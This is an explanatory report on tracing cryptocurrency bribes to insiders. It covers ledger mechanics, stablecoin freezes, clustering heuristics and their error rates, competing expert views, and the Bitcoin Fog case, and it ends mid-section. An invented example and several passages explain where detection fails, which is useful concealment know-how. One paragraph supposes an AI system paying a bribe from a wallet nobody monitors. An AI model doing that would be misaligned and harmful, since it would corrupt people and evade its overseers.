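# Tracing cryptocurrency payments to corrupted insiders

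## What a cryptocurrency payment records and who can read it

A cryptocurrency is a digital asset that people can send to one another without a bank, because a network of computers, rather than a single company, keeps the record of who holds what. This record, called the blockchain, is a ledger to which transactions are added in batches ("blocks"). Each block contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before it, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. With most cryptocurrencies, anyone can download the whole ledger or look up a single entry on a free website, even years after the payment, but the entries don't include names.

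Blockchain analytics combines this public data with outside records to infer who controls addresses on the ledger and where funds went. Police forces, exchanges and journalists have used it to investigate thefts, ransoms and sanctions evasion. Cases involving payments to insiders are smaller and less conspicuous. An insider is a person with trusted access, such as a guard, technician or clerk, whom somebody pays to misuse it. Whether such a payment would be discovered depends first on what it leaves on the ledger and who can interpret the entry.

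### Addresses, keys and transactions

To receive cryptocurrency, a person needs an address, a string of letters and digits that works somewhat like a bank account number. Software generates addresses instantly without requiring an application or a name, and one person may have thousands. Each address has a pair of keys. The software derives the address from the public key, which can be shared with anyone. The holder keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign transactions, and every computer on the network can check the signature without having the key. Anyone who has the private key can spend the funds, and there is no other proof of ownership. A wallet is the software or device that holds the keys to one or more addresses.

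To make a payment, the payer's wallet creates a message with the amount and the recipient's address, signs it and broadcasts it to the network. Some of the computers on the network check the signature and that the payer has the funds, then add the transaction to a block. On Bitcoin, a new block appears about every ten minutes and holds roughly 2,000 transactions. Once the transaction is in a block, the sending address, the receiving address, the amount and the time are permanently public.

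*Bitcoin*, Nakamoto's founding paper of 2008, proposes electronic cash that passes between two parties without a financial institution. Banks protect their customers' privacy by restricting access to the records, which a system that announces every transaction cannot do. The paper's privacy section, reprinted under the title *Bitcoin White Paper*, proposes keeping the keys anonymous instead, much as a stock exchange publishes the time and size of each trade without naming the parties. It also recommends a new key pair for every transaction, but concedes that some linking is unavoidable because addresses that fund the same payment must have had the same owner, an inference from which much of blockchain analytics developed.

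### Outputs and balances

Bitcoin's ledger contains no account balances. It contains outputs, which are sums that some earlier transaction assigned to an address. To pay, a wallet consumes whole unspent outputs and creates new ones. Suppose a payer controls one output of 0.5 bitcoin and another of 0.3, and owes 0.6. Neither is enough, so the wallet uses both as inputs, assigns 0.6 to the payee, returns 0.1999 to the payer and leaves 0.0001 as the network's fee:

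0.5 + 0.3 = 0.6 + 0.1999 + 0.0001

The returned sum is the change, and most wallets send it to a new address. An outsider sees two input addresses and two output addresses, and has to judge which output was the payment. If they judge correctly, they learn three of the payer's addresses, the two inputs and the one that received the change. Analysts use the term "cluster" for a set of addresses that they believe has a single controller.

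Unlike Bitcoin, Ethereum and Tron, two other large blockchains, record a running balance for each address, and a payment subtracts from one balance and adds to another. Payments do not combine inputs or return change, so most of the clues that Bitcoin offers investigators are missing. However, users of these account-based ledgers tend to keep the same address for months or years, and anyone who learns that address can read its whole history.

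### Stablecoins and the power to freeze

Bitcoin's price is too volatile for anyone who wants to pay or receive a fixed sum. A stablecoin is a token held at the value of a currency, usually the dollar. In the common design, an issuer takes in dollars, creates tokens against them and promises to redeem the tokens at par. FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, reported in its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) that more than 250 stablecoins were in circulation by mid-2025, with a combined value above 300 billion dollars. It also reported that stablecoins had become the most popular virtual asset in illicit transactions. The two dominant stablecoins are Tether's USDT, which Fortune (2026) put at 185 billion dollars in April 2026, and Circle's USDC, which it put at 78 billion.

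On Ethereum and Tron, a stablecoin such as USDT is a smart contract, a program on the ledger that keeps its own table of balances. To send USDT, a wallet calls the program, which updates the table and publishes a record of the sender, recipient and amount. The sender usually pays the fee in the blockchain's own coin, so a wallet that holds only USDT needs a little of that coin, and the ledger also records the transfer that supplied it. USDT accounts for much of the activity on Tron. *Decoding TRON* (2025), a study of that ledger's full data, found that nearly half of the users who actively trigger smart contracts there call the USDT contract directly.

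The issuer of a stablecoin can also freeze the tokens in a wallet, which nobody can do with bitcoin. *StableAML* (2026), a study of machine learning for spotting suspicious stablecoin wallets, describes a freeze as the issuer using its privileges in the contract to stop designated addresses from transferring or redeeming their tokens. Circle reserves the same power in its terms for USDC, as *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) notes. The Tron contract for USDT also lets Tether destroy the tokens at a frozen address, after which the company can issue replacements to the rightful owner. A stablecoin in a private wallet is therefore between cash and a bank deposit, since its holder can pay without permission but the issuer can freeze the tokens at any time.

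EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a law firm's guide, lists three triggers for a freeze by Tether: a police request, often made before any formal proceedings; an entry on the United States sanctions list; and the company's own monitoring, which can flag an address for its closeness to illicit flows. Exchanges may also lock USDT held in their own accounts. The first two triggers can lead to very large freezes. In April 2026 Tether (2026) announced that it had frozen 344 million dollars at two addresses after several American authorities passed it information. After the attack on the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, Tether froze more than 1.5 billion dollars within 30 minutes, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*, which brought its total, by its own count, above 7 billion. In both cases someone had already identified the addresses.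 Only the third trigger could catch a payment nobody had reported, and Tether's totals do not show how much of the frozen money it accounts for.

### Self-held wallets and exchange accounts

A user can hold cryptocurrency through a company or in a self-held wallet (regulators say "unhosted"), for which the user has the keys. This difference matters more to an investigator than the choice of coin. A phone app can create a self-held wallet in a minute. When one self-held wallet pays another, no party to the transfer has a legal duty to check a customer or report a suspicion. FATF regards such transfers as a key weakness of the stablecoin system, but acknowledges that data on their scale remain limited.

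A cryptocurrency exchange holds the keys, pools its customers' money, and owes each customer a balance. A guide by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) describes the pattern seen from outside, in which a customer sends funds to a deposit address and the exchange sweeps them into a "hot wallet" that serves its customers generally. ICIJ used this pattern to check its own work when it measured the flow of USDT from three addresses of Huione Group, a Cambodian firm that American authorities accuse of moving money for scammers. It counted a deposit address as an exchange's only if 99 percent of what left it went to such hot wallets. It then compared the hot wallets with lists that exchanges publish to prove their reserves.

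The public trail stops at that point, because a customer who sells USDT for dollars on an exchange causes no blockchain transaction. The exchange just updates the customer's balances in its private database. Outsiders also cannot match deposits with withdrawals, because withdrawals come from the common pool. ICIJ therefore counted only the flows into the exchanges and drew no conclusion about what came out. The exchange can link a deposit to a customer because it assigned the deposit address, and if it checks customers' identities, it also knows the customer's name.

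### The technician's 20,000 dollars

In an invented example, a technician maintains the alarms at a guarded site. Somebody pays the technician 20,000 dollars for breaking the site's rules, in four payments of 5,000 USDT on Tron, all from one address to a self-held wallet on the technician's phone. Some weeks later, the technician sends 12,000 USDT to an exchange that checks customers' identities, sells it for dollars and withdraws the dollars to a bank. The other 8,000 USDT stays in the wallet.

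| Who is looking | The four payments | The transfer to the exchange | The sale and the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Two unnamed addresses, the amounts and times | One more transfer, perhaps with the exchange's name attached | Nothing |
| An analytics firm | The same, with any label on the payer's address or on the funds behind it | The exchange's name, but not the customer's | Nothing |
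| The stablecoin issuer | The same ledger, with private information from police; it can freeze either address | The same ledger | Nothing about the customer |
| The exchange | Nothing, until the deposit gives it a reason to look back | The customer's name and the history of the sending address | The price, the time and the bank account |
| The tax authority | The ledger, if it looks | The ledger, if it looks | What the exchange reports and the technician declares |
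| The employer | The ledger, with nothing to connect it to the technician | The same | Nothing |

The labels in the second row, which analytics firms sell, tie an address to a named person, service or crime. They can be wrong. GIJN reports that an explorer attributed one address to the exchange HTX when a different exchange, Kyrrex, was using it. Labels can also be late. Analytics firms keep tying addresses to crimes long after the payments, so their published totals for past years rise. Tether claims, according to The Paypers, that it had frozen 99 percent of the addresses on one list of Iranian wallets before Chainalysis, a leading analytics firm, tagged them as Iranian. Tether was defending itself against critics, but one would expect such a lag because police tell issuers things that are not on the ledger. In the technician's case there may be no label at all. If the payer bought the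 USDT at an ordinary exchange and moved it once, the history behind the four payments looks clean to everyone listed in the table.

Tether, the issuer, can freeze the 20,000 dollars but does not know whose they are, because the technician never bought from Tether or redeemed anything with it. Retail holders deal with exchanges and other intermediaries instead. Once the 12,000 USDT has entered the exchange's pool, a freeze would block money that backs other customers' balances, so the practical remedy is for the exchange to lock the account.

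Only the exchange, then, has both the ledger entry and the technician's name, and it gets them only when the technician chooses to make a deposit there. It may screen the deposit with analytics software, file a report if something looks wrong, and hand over its records if investigators subpoena them. The exchange never handles the remaining 8,000 USDT. If the technician spends it with someone who accepts USDT directly, no company learns a name from that payment.

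The employer knows who has access to the alarms, who is in debt and who has begun to work odd hours. It could open the blockchain on any office computer, but nobody can search it by a person's name. A security manager who had the technician's wallet address could read all four payments in a few minutes.

### Tracing and detection

Tracing means following funds from a payment or address that investigators already know is relevant, while detection means finding a suspicious payment without such a starting point. Detection is much harder, though people often treat the two as one ability, perhaps because both use the same public ledger.

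Tracing the technician is simple once investigators have an address to start from. Suppose police arrest the payer and find a wallet on the payer's laptop. The ledger shows four transfers to one address and a later transfer from there to an exchange, and a subpoena to the exchange produces the technician's name. The size of the ledger hardly matters, because the investigator reads only the entries connected to the known address. To find a starting address, GIJN directs reporters to court records, sanctions lists, police reports and the receipts of scam victims. ICIJ found Huione's addresses in the firm's own quarterly financial reports. A bribe produces few such documents, because there is no victim with a receipt and both parties want to keep the payment secret.

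Bribes are hard to detect from the ledger alone. A transfer of 5,000 USDT between two unlabelled addresses could be a bribe, a month's pay for a programmer abroad, a loan to a cousin or the price of a used car, and nothing in the entry distinguishes them. *Decoding TRON* counted 1,750,695,957 transfers of USDT on Tron and 805 occasions on which Tether blacklisted an address, or about one for every 2.2 million transfers. This is only a rough guide to scale, since a single blacklisted address may be behind thousands of transfers and Tether will not freeze everything it suspects. A screening rule that caught every bribe and wrongly flagged only one innocent transfer in 10,000 would raise some 175,000 false alarms over those 1.75 billion transfers. Even if 1,000 of the transfers were bribes, only about one alarm in 176 would be right.

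Researchers are building models that could improve on that invented rule. *StableAML* uses the complete history of USDT and USDC on Ethereum to compute 68 features of each wallet's behaviour and separate suspicious wallets from the rest. However, its examples of suspicious wallets come from hacks, phishing, sanctions lists and issuer freezes, all cases that someone had already found. A model trained on them learns what launderers do with stolen money. The technician has no stolen money to launder, and four payments into a new wallet and one transfer out give the model very little to detect.

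## Three answers to whether a payment to an insider would surface

People who work on cryptocurrency crime disagree about whether the 20,000-dollar payment to the technician would be discovered. Police investigators and analytics firms tend to think it eventually would be. Anti-corruption groups accept that the ledger would contain the evidence, but doubt that anyone would know to look for it. Reporters who have studied the exchanges think that people with money to hide are ahead of those who trace it. Many developers of privacy software also expect concealment to work, and add that honest people are entitled to it.

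### The case that the payment will surface

Perianne Boring, founder and chair of the Digital Chamber, an American industry group, gave a plain version of this view in February 2026, when alleged ransom notes in a missing-person case asked for bitcoin. In Fox Business' *Crypto expert explains why bitcoin makes 'perfect record' for tracking down criminals*, she argues that the public ledger leaves criminals "no way to hide those tracks". She accepts that a criminal can hold bitcoin privately, but says they will eventually want dollars, yen or euros, and that the companies that change the money are regulated businesses that know their customers' names. She thinks mixers, services that pool many users' coins to hide which withdrawal belongs to which deposit, only "confuse things a little bit".

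Guy Ficco, then head of criminal investigation at the IRS, the American tax authority, came to a similar view. In TRM Labs' *Every Crime Is a Financial Crime* (2025), he recalls first assuming that cryptocurrency was anonymous and that his agents would never find anybody. Then they worked through the problem and found it "actually quite simple to follow a blockchain". Every new agent now learns to do it at the academy.

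Marrinan (2025), in *Blockchain*, argues that an entry that means nothing to anyone today can become evidence years later, when police seize a phone or an analyst labels an address. His example is the theft of 120,000 bitcoin from an exchange in 2016, which led to two arrests in 2022. "All a good investigator needs is time," he writes. On this view, the technician always risks discovery, because the four payments will still be on the ledger when somebody has a reason to examine them.

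Marrinan also believes that investigators can use data to find suspects as well as convict them. He spent four years studying crypto ATMs, machines that exchange cash for cryptocurrency, and says that his dataset, combined with the ledger, helped identify terrorist financiers and fraudsters. On behalf of Chainalysis, Burns Koven (2026) made a related argument to a United States Senate committee, saying that analytics lets authorities find more victims and disrupt whole networks instead of relying on one-off investigations.

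These arguments are mostly about tracing, and they don't show that anyone would detect the technician's payments. In the thefts and ransoms that Boring and Marrinan discuss, a victim gives investigators their starting point. Marrinan himself writes of the police that "if the whale is big enough, they will catch it", and 20,000 dollars is a small sum by that standard.

Most of the people who hold this view also gain when others accept it. The Digital Chamber promotes digital assets and would like lawmakers to see them as a poor tool for crime. Chainalysis and TRM Labs sell tracing software. Ficco was speaking on TRM's podcast, his agents train on its tools, and forfeited assets help fund his agency's forfeiture work. Marrinan runs a consultancy. The people making these claims have also worked on far more cases than most of their critics, so their interest is a reason to check the claims rather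 than dismiss them.

### The case that a visible payment can go unnoticed

The Basel Institute on Governance's *Crypto* (2025) accepts much of this. It calls the permanent record a vulnerability peculiar to cryptocurrency bribes, since the evidence stays available forever once investigators can tie an address to a suspect. But it says bribes are hard to identify unless investigators already know of the scheme or have suspected accomplices' addresses. The institute suggests that this might be why no major case had yet surfaced, though it lists smaller ones from Ukraine, China and Hong Kong.

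However, the lack of major cases is weak evidence, because we would see the same lack whether many people paid bribes in cryptocurrency unnoticed or hardly anyone paid them. The institute acknowledges that there is little research and few closed cases, so its claim depends on what a bribe looks like on the ledger, not on any count of bribes that investigators missed.

Chainalysis supports that narrower point, although its commercial interest favors the opposite view. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), the firm's annual survey, generally leaves out revenue from crimes such as traditional drug trafficking, because those payments are "virtually indistinguishable from licit transactions in on-chain data". Police with outside information can still investigate them, and Chainalysis counts the money once it has confirmation. It added 8.7 billion dollars in creditors' claims against FTX, a failed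 exchange, to its 2022 total after a court convicted FTX's former chief executive of fraud. Similarly, Chainalysis would probably learn from prosecutors that a payment to the technician was a bribe, and only then count it.

Greytak and Burkhart (2026) make a broader argument in *Crypto's Dirty Money Problem*, written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S. They agree that police have repeatedly traced funds and built cases from the ledger. They cite the Justice Department's recovery of 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin that Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company, paid as ransom. But they argue that a payment can be visible to everyone while the person behind it remains unidentified, and that tracing afterwards doesn't replace a company's duty to check customers and report suspicions at the time.

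They also argue that a corrupt official doesn't need perfect anonymity if the official's name, wallet, exchange account and assets are separated enough to slow investigators down. Delay matters more for small bribes than for large ones, because police will spend months on a billion-dollar theft but may give up on a $20,000 bribe after a few unanswered requests.

Both organisations have their own reasons to stress the difficulty. The Basel Institute trains investigators to follow money across blockchains. Greytak and Burkhart wrote their report while Congress was considering cryptocurrency legislation, to persuade it to impose the reporting duties they say are missing.

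### The case that concealment and lax exchanges win

The Coin Laundry, a 2025 investigation by ICIJ and 37 media partners, examined how criminals' funds reach the large exchanges. It found that police often struggle to trace the money because it passes through many anonymous wallets and automated services swap one cryptocurrency for another without checking who the customer is. After a swap, an analyst may have to work backwards by hand to find where the money came from. John Griffin, who studies blockchain data at the University of Texas, told ICIJ that most exchanges treat money from such services as clean.

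Exchanges earn most of their revenue from transaction fees, so they lose money when they turn customers away. More than a dozen former compliance workers told ICIJ and the Toronto Star that they could hardly keep up. One who had worked at the exchange OKX said staff had a few minutes for each alert. Alessio Della Santa, who used to work at Binance, said he reviewed cases worth two or three dollars and could not see customers' home addresses. He said catching criminals mostly meant waiting "for them to mess up something". ICIJ also obtained customer files in which the named account holders appeared to be fronts for somebody else.

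The exchanges dispute this. Binance told ICIJ that it devotes more than 1,280 employees to keeping its platform safe, and OKX said that it reviews every alert thoroughly. American supervision of the exchanges is shrinking, according to ICIJ's *As crypto industry expands, U.S. slashes office examining dirty money safeguards*, which reported staff cuts in the IRS office that examines them.

A careless exchange protects a single insider less than it might seem to. It might accept the technician's 12,000 USDT without raising an alert, but it would still have a name and a bank account on file if police asked later. Carelessness therefore hinders detection more than tracing, unless the customer used someone else's identity.

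ICIJ has an interest in exposing institutional failure, and some of its sources are former employees or people who sell investigations. It also noticed a conflict of interest among the firms that trace payments. Some of the biggest analytics firms sell software to exchanges and hesitate to publicly link mainstream exchanges to dirty money.

Developers of privacy tools start by asking why strangers should be able to read people's payments at all. The Ethereum Foundation (2025), which supports work on the Ethereum blockchain, compares financial privacy to closing the door of a room or casting a secret ballot, and wants it built into the core of the system. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, distrusts governments and companies that collect personal data. *Web3 Devs Must Prioritise Privacy As Govt Can't Be Trusted* (McDonald, 2025) quotes an essay in which he wrote, "Whoever has the information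 has the power."

Hester Peirce, a commissioner of the SEC, the American securities regulator, supports them in *Privacy in the House*, a speech from December 2025. She says that mixers let people give to charity, get paid or lend to a friend without making the transaction public. She wants the government to pursue criminals who misuse these tools, but to stop treating privacy as a sign of criminal intent. The more that honest people use mixers, the less an investigator can infer from finding one in somebody's transaction history, though Peirce does not draw this conclusion herself. She also offers no evidence on how well mixers conceal a payment, and a legitimate tool can still fail to hide one.

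Developers disagree about how far privacy should go. *Ethereum Privacy*, a roadmap on an Ethereum research forum, calls for unconditional privacy in which nobody has to prove their innocence. A co-author of the Privacy Pools paper objected in the discussion below it. He thought privacy by default was a bad idea unless users also got tools to dissociate themselves from others, because honest users would otherwise be forced to provide cover for hackers. *Ethereum Privacy* also notes that users of Tornado Cash, a well-known mixer, and Zcash, a cryptocurrency with hidden transactions, can choose to show their records to an authority. Honest users might welcome that option, but a bribed technician is unlikely to use it. Developers also have a personal stake, because governments could impose the duties of financial firms on them. Peirce opposes this where developers neither hold users' assets nor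 can override users' choices.

### The facts in dispute

Whether people ought to have financial privacy is a question of values that evidence from cases cannot settle. The rest of the disagreement is about five questions of fact.

The reliability of links between addresses is the easiest to test, because police sometimes seize a service's own records. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) describes an academic study that compared Chainalysis's data with the known addresses of three illicit services. False positives were below 0.2 percent for all three, but the software found only 25, 79 and 95 percent of the addresses. If it produced similarly few false links on private individuals' wallets and missed fewer addresses, that would support Ficco's confidence. Frequent misses would support the Basel Institute's position, and frequent false links would harm everyone who relies on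 tracing.

The useful evidence on mixers and privacy coins (cryptocurrencies that can hide the sender, recipient or amount) is how investigators traced payments through them. If they regularly follow payments using ledger data alone, Boring is right that mixers are a minor nuisance. If they succeed only after seizing a server or catching a user's mistake, Della Santa's account is closer to the truth. Chainalysis left Monero, a popular privacy coin, out of its 2025 report, so its totals provide no evidence about that coin.

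Criminals also move funds between blockchains, through systems called bridges. Chainalysis found that ransomware groups, who extort money by locking or stealing data, used mixers much less in 2024 and relied more on bridges. This shows that the groups expect bridges to hide their funds, but not whether bridges do. To judge that, one would need to know how much of a known sum investigators followed across a bridge, and how much labour it took. Even a small bribe is traceable if software can do the work automatically, but if it takes specialists several weeks, investigators may not follow the trail even when it is intact.

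Boring's claim about cashing out can be tested by checking how often exchange records name the person who actually received the money. A high rate would support her, while many borrowed identities would support ICIJ. The number of recipients who cash out at all also matters. According to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, ransomware groups still relied on centralised exchanges for about 39 percent of their outflows in 2024, but were leaving more than ever in personal wallets. The report attributes this largely to fear of the police. Their reluctance to cash out is a success of a kind, but it weakens Boring's argument that criminals must do so.

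For payments to insiders, the most important question is what starts an inquiry. If bribery cases often began with an exchange's report or a screening alert, the ledger would be helping to detect bribes, as Marrinan hopes. If they began with informants, audits or arrests for something else, the Basel Institute would be right. Case files are a biased sample, however, because they cover only bribes that somebody found.

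The analytics firms' revised totals are ambiguous for a related reason. They show that old payments do come to light, but also that a great deal goes unrecognised at the time. Chainalysis raised its estimate of illicit flows in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year, and its estimate for 2024 from $40.9 billion to $57.2 billion, according to Gizmodo's *Illicit crypto flows climbed to $154 billion in 2025*. TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* credits part of the rise in 2025 to better attribution. A cleaner test would be for an authority to send mock bribes to volunteers and see whether any exchange or analytics firm reported them. Neither Boring nor her critics cite such a test.

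None of them discusses an AI system as the payer, either. A payment that software signs without a person's approval looks like any other on the ledger, though the evidence outside the ledger would differ. Police could not arrest the payer or offer it a deal to testify, but the company running the system might have logs of everything it did. If the company keeps such logs and somebody reads them, an AI system's payment could be easier to discover than a human's. But investigators would have to start from the technician if an AI system can fund and use a wallet that nobody monitors.

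## How reliably can addresses be tied to one owner?

An investigator who has found one address needs to know which others the same person controls. Analysts who group addresses into clusters can make two kinds of error. A false positive links addresses that belong to different people and can cast suspicion on an uninvolved person. A false negative is a missed link, which leaves part of the owner's money untraced.

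### How two rules build a cluster

Suppose a payer controls address A, which holds 0.4 bitcoin, and address B, which holds 0.7, and owes somebody 1.0 bitcoin. The payer's wallet uses both sums as inputs, sends 1.0 to the payee's address C, returns 0.099 in change to a new address D and leaves 0.001 as the fee:

0.4 + 0.7 = 1.0 + 0.099 + 0.001

Under the shared-input rule, the analyst infers that A and B have the same owner, because spending from both required both private keys and people rarely give those to strangers. The rule gives no information about C and D.

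Analysts use the change rule to guess whether C or D belongs to the payer. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (Möser and Narayanan, 2021) lists the clues they rely on.

| Clue | In the example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets avoid unnecessary inputs | Either input alone could have paid 0.099, so 0.099 is probably the change | Some users combine small sums on purpose |
| People often pay round sums | 1.0 is round and 0.099 is not | A price in dollars rarely comes to a round sum in bitcoin |
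| Change usually goes to the same type of address as the inputs | D has the same format as A and B, while C has another | Wallet makers switch to new formats |
| Change often goes to a new address | D is new, while C has received money before | Payees use new addresses too |
| Each wallet program builds transactions in its own way | Whoever later spends the 0.099 uses the same technical settings as the payer | Strangers may use the same program, and owners change programs |

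In this example, all five clues suggest that D belongs to the payer, so the analyst puts A, B and D in one cluster and assigns C to the payee. The payer may later confirm this guess by accident. If somebody pays another 0.2 bitcoin to A and the payer spends it together with the 0.099 at D, the shared-input rule links D to A directly.

Suppose the analyst mistakes C for the change. Clustering software applies the rule that if A belongs with C, and C belongs with E, then A belongs with E. If the payer has 30 addresses and the payee has 50, this one mistake produces a single cluster of 80, in which 1,500 pairs of addresses falsely appear to share an owner. If the payee once sold drugs on a darknet market (a hidden website for illegal goods) and one of the 50 addresses is labeled as such, the payer will look like a drug dealer.

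The shared-input rule fails when several users combine their payments in a CoinJoin, since each user signs only for their own money. It also failed badly at Mt. Gox, an early exchange that for a time let customers import private keys from their own wallets. Harrigan and Fretter (2016), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, found that the rule had put more than 10 million addresses into the Mt. Gox cluster. They left that cluster out of their count of large clusters because of the false links.

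Harrigan and Fretter knew of no published method for splitting a cluster that wrongly combines different owners' addresses, but they found a warning sign. Clusters normally grow by taking in one small cluster, usually a single address, at a time. Two large clusters seldom merge, and when they do, the link may well be false. Harrigan and Fretter examined the 0.01 percent of transactions that caused the largest jumps in cluster size during Mt. Gox's lifetime and found that most spent money from the Mt. Gox cluster. Other researchers have programmed their software not to merge a cluster labeled as an exchange with one labeled as a darknet market.

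### Clustering on Ethereum and Tron

Neither rule helps with the technician's four payments, because a USDT transfer on Tron has one sender and returns no change. On account-based chains like Tron, analysts can use exchanges' deposit addresses instead. They recognise these addresses, as ICIJ did, by seeing the money move on to a hot wallet. An exchange normally assigns each deposit address to one customer, so if two self-held wallets send money to the same deposit address, the analyst infers that both belong to that customer.

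If the technician received two of the payments in one wallet and two in another, and later sent money from both to the same exchange account, the deposits would link the wallets. Until then, this method could not link them.

Grouping addresses that send to the same deposit address can also wrongly assign different people's addresses to one owner. A person may repay a loan by sending USDT to a friend's deposit address, and a small shop may give its deposit address to every customer. Analysts can discard deposit addresses with many senders, but this also removes some correct links. No cut-off can distinguish a customer who uses three wallets from one who uses one wallet and is paid by two friends, since both deposit addresses have three senders.

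The source of the coin used to pay a new wallet's fees is a weaker clue to who owns it. The owner may have sent that coin from another of their wallets, but it may equally have come from a friend or from an exchange, which supplies thousands of unrelated people.

If the technician uses only one address, as many users of these chains do, there is nothing to cluster, and the investigator's only task is to identify its owner.

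### Where the names come from

In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Meiklejohn and colleagues labeled businesses' addresses by becoming customers. They opened accounts, made deposits and withdrawals, and bought goods, noting which addresses each business used. Because a business's addresses often belonged to one large cluster, a single purchase could label many addresses besides the one it involved. Fröwis, Gottschalk and colleagues (2019) say that one label can remove the anonymity of hundreds of thousands of addresses.

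This works because large services account for much of the activity on the ledger. Harrigan and Fretter counted 1,955 clusters with between 1,000 and 10 million addresses each. Together they held 16 percent of all Bitcoin addresses and accounted for 23 percent of transaction outputs, so an analyst who labelled them would know one side of many payments. Some services are harder to label. Coinbase, a large American exchange, arranged its transactions so that the shared-input rule alone did not group its addresses into one cluster.

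Police have sources that researchers lack. When they seize a service's server, they may get its own list of addresses. That list is better evidence than any inference, but police often get it only after the service has closed. A subpoena to an exchange can produce a customer's name, but only for addresses the investigator already knows to ask about. Leaked records can name many customers at once, but someone has to verify that the file is genuine.

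A test purchase can tie an address to a business, but nobody can make a test purchase from a bribed technician. The person who pays the bribe knows whose address it is but has no reason to label it publicly. Tying an address to a private person therefore usually requires a subpoena, a seizure or a leak.

Labels can also be vague or false, and someone might even plant a false one on purpose. Fröwis and colleagues note that an address labelled "ransomware" might belong to the attacker, a victim or someone only loosely connected with the case. They warn that unreliable labels can lead to innocent people being suspected or even convicted. If an analyst attaches a false label to a large cluster, the mistake spreads to every address in it.

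Seven requirements for evidence that ties an address to an owner have been derived from the criminal procedure and data protection law of several countries. Investigators must process the data lawfully, and the evidence must be authentic, reliable and verifiable. A qualified person must do the analysis, there must be an unbroken chain of evidence, and the accused must be able to inspect the records. In practice, each address label should carry a history of who added it, when and on what grounds. Without that history, a second analyst who finds the same label in another database can't tell whether it's independent confirmation or a copy.

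### What the accuracy tests measured

To test a clustering rule, researchers need addresses whose owners they already know, and such data are scarce. Jonas Nick found some for his 2015 master's thesis at ETH Zurich. Lightweight Bitcoin wallets do not store the whole ledger, so they send other computers a compact filter describing the transactions they need. A flaw in one wallet program's filters let Nick recover the addresses in 37,585 users' wallets. According to Fröwis and colleagues, the shared-input rule alone linked an average of 69.34 percent of the addresses.

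Nick's test is especially relevant to bribery because it examined ordinary users' wallets rather than large services. The rule found 69 percent of the true links, leaving almost a third of the addresses unlinked. The 69 percent figure doesn't measure how many of the rule's links were false, and the test covered one kind of wallet more than a decade ago.

Harrigan and Fretter explained why such a simple rule works. Users could avoid most links by taking a new address for every payment and not combining old ones, but many don't. Fretter worked for Elliptic, an analytics firm, but the measurements came from the public ledger and others can repeat them. If the technician took the bribe in bitcoin at four new addresses and then sent the whole sum to an exchange in one transaction, that transaction would link all four addresses.

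Möser and Narayanan tested the change rule on a much larger scale. They searched Bitcoin's ledger up to June 2021 for transactions in which the payer later revealed which output was the change, as in the example of D and A above. They found about 53 million candidates, removed doubtful ones, such as those in which both outputs seemed to belong to the payer, and kept 35.26 million. They then applied 26 versions of the rule to each transaction and checked the guesses.

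Most rules for identifying change outputs made few mistakes but found only 10 to 30 percent of the outputs. Their success varied over the years as wallet programs changed and round payments became rarer. A machine-learning model that combined the clues found about twice as many change outputs as a simple vote among the rules, with the same low false-positive rate.

However, when Möser and Narayanan used the model's guesses to cluster the whole ledger, unrelated clusters merged, even though they had set a strict threshold. The ledger contained 495 million transactions with two outputs, so a rule that guessed wrongly in only one in 1,000 of them would create about 495,000 false links, any of which might join two large clusters. Möser and Narayanan prevented the worst mergers by adding constraints on which clusters could join. They also found that estimates of the money flowing from darknet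 markets to exchanges, or of how quickly bitcoins circulate, can be off by at least 11 to 14 percent if researchers don't fully account for the choice of clustering method.

They acknowledge that their test repeats the mistakes of the shared-input rule, which supplies its correct answers, and over-represents people who reuse and combine addresses. In the test, 38.9 percent of transactions had three or more inputs, compared with 7.6 percent of the ordinary transactions whose change output was still unknown. Careful users would appear less often in the test, and their addresses might be harder to cluster.

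None of these studies tested the products that police buy. Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025) tested Chainalysis, the market leader, in *Ghost Clusters*, the study that Marrinan summarised. They interviewed police investigators about how they trace funds, then compared Chainalysis's attributions with the seized records of the mixer BestMixer and the darknet markets Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. They checked how many addresses matched, how much of the money flow the software captured and whether it identified what different addresses were for.

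As Marrinan's summary indicated, false links were rare but coverage varied widely, from 24.54 to 94.85 percent. Lubbertsen and colleagues call the result a reliable lower bound, meaning that the addresses the software links to a service mostly do belong to it, but the software may miss many others. Coverage changed over time and depended heavily on whether Chainalysis had labelled certain key addresses. Lubbertsen and colleagues also added a second company's data and found that results from one provider were hard to generalise to another.

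This study is the best public evidence on a commercial product. It supports treating a Chainalysis label as a strong lead, but not treating the absence of a label as a sign of innocence. The study covers three large criminal services, whose many transactions give the software a lot of data. It doesn't show how often the software would correctly link two private wallets.

### The dispute over Bitcoin Fog

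American courts have had to decide how much of this evidence a jury may hear. The leading dispute arose in the prosecution of Roman Sterlingov, a Russian-Swedish national accused of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that operated from 2011 to 2021. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bitcoin Fog Operator Convicted of Money Laundering Conspiracy*, the service moved more than 1.2 million bitcoin, worth about $400 million at the time, and most of it came from darknet markets. Prosecutors used Chainalysis's Reactor software to work out which addresses belonged to Bitcoin Fog and to those markets.

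Sterlingov's lawyers attacked Chainalysis's tracing software. Accounting Today's *Wall Street-backed crypto tracer under attack ahead of trial* reported that no defendant had gone to such lengths to undermine Chainalysis, which had 1,200 customers, including government agencies in 50 countries. One of the lawyers, Tor Ekeland, called the company's work "junk science".

Judge Randolph Moss held hearings under the Daubert standard, which American federal courts use to decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury. Judges consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs and whether specialists accept it.

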